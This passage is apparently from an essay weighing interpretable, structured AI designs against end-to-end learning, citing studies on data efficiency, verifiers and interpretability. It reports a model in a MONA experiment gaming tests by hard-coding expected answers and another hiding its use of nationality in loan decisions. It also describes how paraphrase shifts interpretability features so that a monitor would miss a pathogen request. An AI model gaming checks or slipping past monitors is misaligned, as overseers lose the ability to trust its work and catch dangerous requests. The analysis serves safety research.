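This is the data-processing inequality. No later stage can recover from Z the information that the program drops when it computes Z. The loss is zero exactly when the last term is zero, meaning Z contains everything in the input that is relevant to the answer.

Suppose that half of all knee X-rays show a bone spur and half, independently, show narrowing of the joint, and that arthritis is severe exactly when both are present. The X-ray then provides 0.81 bits of information about severity. An intermediate result that reports only the spur provides 0.31 bits, and the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. One that reports both signs keeps all 0.81 bits, even though it leaves out almost everything else in the image.

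The inequality applies to end-to-end networks too, since each layer can only pass on information it receives. But end-to-end training can adjust what the network drops according to the effect on the final answer, whereas a designer who fixes Z has to choose in advance. A side channel around the concepts reduces the information lost, but people cannot read the channel.

The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, so writing down 83 and 97 adds no information, but it saves the reader more than twenty divisions. An intermediate result can save the next stage work in the same way.

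### Why a restricted model can do better with little data

The information argument describes the best possible predictor, but a real model must learn from a limited number of examples, and a model with more freedom can fit accidental patterns in those examples. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) traces the usual explanation to Baxter, who treated built-in knowledge as a restriction on which models training may choose. The restriction can introduce a systematic error, but it reduces the error due to chance.

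Suppose one model predicts a patient's recovery time from a weighted sum of 100 measurements, and another uses only 10 summary concepts. With n patients and suitable units, the errors above the unavoidable minimum are roughly

100/n for the full model, and 10/n + 0.09 for the restricted one,

where 0.09 is the cost of the information that the concepts leave out. With 500 patients, the errors are 0.20 and 0.11, so the restricted model is better. The two are equal at 1,000 patients. With 10,000, the full model's error is 0.01 and the restricted model's is 0.091.

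*Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* gives an example with neural networks. Researchers often train an ordinary network on transformed copies of their data, hoping it will learn a symmetry by itself. In the experiment, this method never reached the target accuracy with amounts of data that were enough for a network with the symmetry built in. The network with built-in symmetry had an advantage because it in effect averaged over the transformed versions of each test input.

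Koh and colleagues' knee model likewise needed about a quarter of the usual amount of data. Hospitals often have few labelled scans, so designed steps are more likely to improve the accuracy of a model trained on scans than that of a language model trained on much of the internet.

### Parts that learn the wrong task

An engineer who trains the parts of a system separately has to give each part its own goal, and meeting that goal may not improve the whole system. Suppose a car's cameras record 990 distant parked cars and 10 pedestrians near the road. One detector misses 10 cars and 5 pedestrians, and another misses 40 cars and no pedestrians. If the engineer counts every missed object equally, the first detector scores better, with 15 errors to 40, although the second is much safer. Training the detector on the quality of the car's path would favour the second, provided that the path score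 penalises hitting people.

The engineer could instead give pedestrians more weight, but then she would have to anticipate every object that matters. Joint training avoids this problem, and it produced fewer errors than separate training in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment. But it also means the parts can come to pass information to each other in a form that people can't read.

This objection depends on the final score measuring what people want. In Google DeepMind's loan experiment the score did not, and MONA prevented the hidden use of nationality by giving each step its own goal. Separate goals are therefore a weakness only when the overall goal is right, since they protect against a wrong one.

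### Competition between developers

Even if a structured system is safer, its developers may lose customers if it is less capable than competing systems. Suppose an unrestricted agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 5 of them, while a restricted agent completes 70 and breaks no rules. If each completed task is worth $10 to the customer, the unrestricted agent is worth $800 and the restricted one $700. If the customer also pays $30 for each violation, the unrestricted agent's value falls to $650, making the restricted agent the better purchase.

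The result therefore depends partly on who pays for the harm. If violations hurt strangers who receive no compensation, the customer has no financial reason to choose the restricted agent and would do so only because of laws, liability or conscience. A small disadvantage could also grow if companies use each generation of models to build the next. Losing 5% of capability in each of ten generations would leave about 60%.

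The pressure is weaker where adding structure has few drawbacks. In one large comparison, asking for a fixed format did not lower the newest models' average scores. Some checks on actions raised task success, and AI has made verified software much cheaper. The pressure is stronger for designs that multiply computing costs, as the architectures in *The Verifier Tax* did. It is also hard to resist when anyone can download a dangerous model, which is partly why ARIA changed its plan. Developers may therefore choose end-to-end systems even when society would prefer something else, but this doesn't show that those systems work better.

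### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If the set of good models is large enough, it probably contains some that people can understand.

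Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. On records from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The readable pneumonia model that revealed the asthma error also used tabular data, in which each column already has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure.

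Predictions of rearrest cannot be very accurate, because the data omit much of what determines whether someone is arrested again. Once several models are close to the highest achievable accuracy, they are difficult to tell apart. At 65% accuracy on 1,000 people, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points. A simple model then has a good chance of being among the best.

Images and language are different because the input often almost fully determines the answer, so a more complicated model can keep improving. A single pixel also means nothing to a reader. Rudin and her colleagues have built an image network that compares parts of a bird with parts of training photographs, but it still relies on an ordinary neural network to determine which parts look alike. Her argument also doesn't establish that a readable model exists for a particular task. It is a good reason to try one before using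 a black box for a loan or bail decision, but a much weaker reason to expect a readable replacement for a large language model.

### Free search with a strict check

Designers can also let a model search for solutions by any method and impose structure only on how those solutions are checked. Sutton's 2001 essay supports a version of this idea. Early chess programmers wrote rules for choosing moves, but as the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways and made the programs unreliable. Programs that searched ahead could test each move themselves. Sutton concluded that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself, because a system that depends on human checking cannot grow beyond what people can understand.

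In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the researcher Jason Wei argues that tasks with easily checked answers are also easier to train AI on, because each attempt can receive quick and reliable feedback. For other tasks, checking an answer is harder than proposing one. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it improves people's health.

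Most of the general arguments for end-to-end learning do not apply to this design. A proof checker contains no human advice about how to find a proof, so the bitter lesson is no reason to remove it. The model also receives the whole input, so it loses no information. Most of the extra computation goes into rejected attempts. A model needs two attempts on average if half of its solutions pass, and 100 if 1% pass.

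However, the design gives up readable intermediate results, so everything depends on the specification. Wei writes that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", and that applies to flawed checks too. A model trained against a flawed check may learn to exploit the flaw, as when a model in a MONA experiment wrote a program that merely listed the expected test answers. A safety check also has to be independent of the system being checked, whereas Sutton wants an AI system to verify its own knowledge. People must still understand the specification, and the one for Signal's encryption, together with its processor model, runs to 26,000 lines.

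### Explaining a network after training

A rival approach to transparency does not change the network or its training, but tries to explain the result afterwards. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) call a model interpretable if people can understand it as built, and use "explainability" for secondary methods applied to models too complex to understand directly. Because the network stays the same, explaining it does not reduce its capability, and a developer need not fear losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

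Rudin objects that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the network in every case would be the network itself. Sharkey, Batson and other interpretability researchers write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the field still has a long way to go before it makes satisfactory progress on most of its goals, which include monitoring models for dangerous reasoning and correcting their behaviour.

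*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether understanding a model's internal numbers makes it possible to correct its mistakes. The researchers gave two small language models 400 messages from or about patients, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Given a random hazardous message and a random harmless one, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

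They tried four ways of changing the models' internal numbers to correct the missed hazards.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing named concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Amplifying features found after training | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching one layer, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing towards the pattern of correct detections, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

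Even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The first row is for a model with a built-in concept layer, so the result also counts against that approach. Changing concepts related to the hazard did no better than changing random ones.

Basu and colleagues calculate a 53-point gap between what Qwen represents and what it does by subtracting a detection rate from a ranking score, which are different measures. Their software also searched the answers for keywords, so it missed some valid warnings. A better method of reading the answers raised Qwen's measured detection rate to 73%. The probe's score may be inflated too. Of the 400 messages, a doctor had invented 200, including 132 of the hazardous ones, and the other 200 were real and mostly harmless. A probe that only recognised which messages were invented would score about 83%. The evidence for the failure to correct errors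 is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap, though it covers only two small models and one task.

A probe may be more useful as an alarm. Basu and colleagues suggest using one to flag cases for human review, which adds structure to the checking process without changing the model. The alarm has to keep working when someone rewords a message.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examined how well another kind of explanation holds up when the input is reworded. Researchers often train an interpretable replacement network, which imitates part of a language model using a small number of active features that people can label. In one example, the leading features for a sentence about growing a pathogen were about that subject. After a slight paraphrase, they were about workplace culture, and a reviewer who relied on them would have approved the request.

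In tests on five families of small models, replacing a single word with a synonym left roughly 9 to 16 of the 20 most active features in place, depending on the model and type of replacement. Rewriting the whole sentence left roughly 2 to 11 in place. These figures are for the layer where the features changed most.

Testing particular paraphrases cannot show how bad the worst one would be. Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to calculate an upper limit on how much a replacement network can differ from the part it imitates, across a whole region of the model's internal numbers around a sentence. Retraining a replacement network for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, partly to lower this limit cut the limit by about 90%. But the verifier could guarantee survival under rewording for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features.

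Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the smallest paraphrases. A faithful explanation should change when the model's behavior does. So far the method verifies layers separately, and the researchers have not yet combined these results into a guarantee for a complete language model. Basu and colleagues' probe, a different tool, may be more stable, but they tested it on a fixed set of messages that nobody had reworded to fool it.
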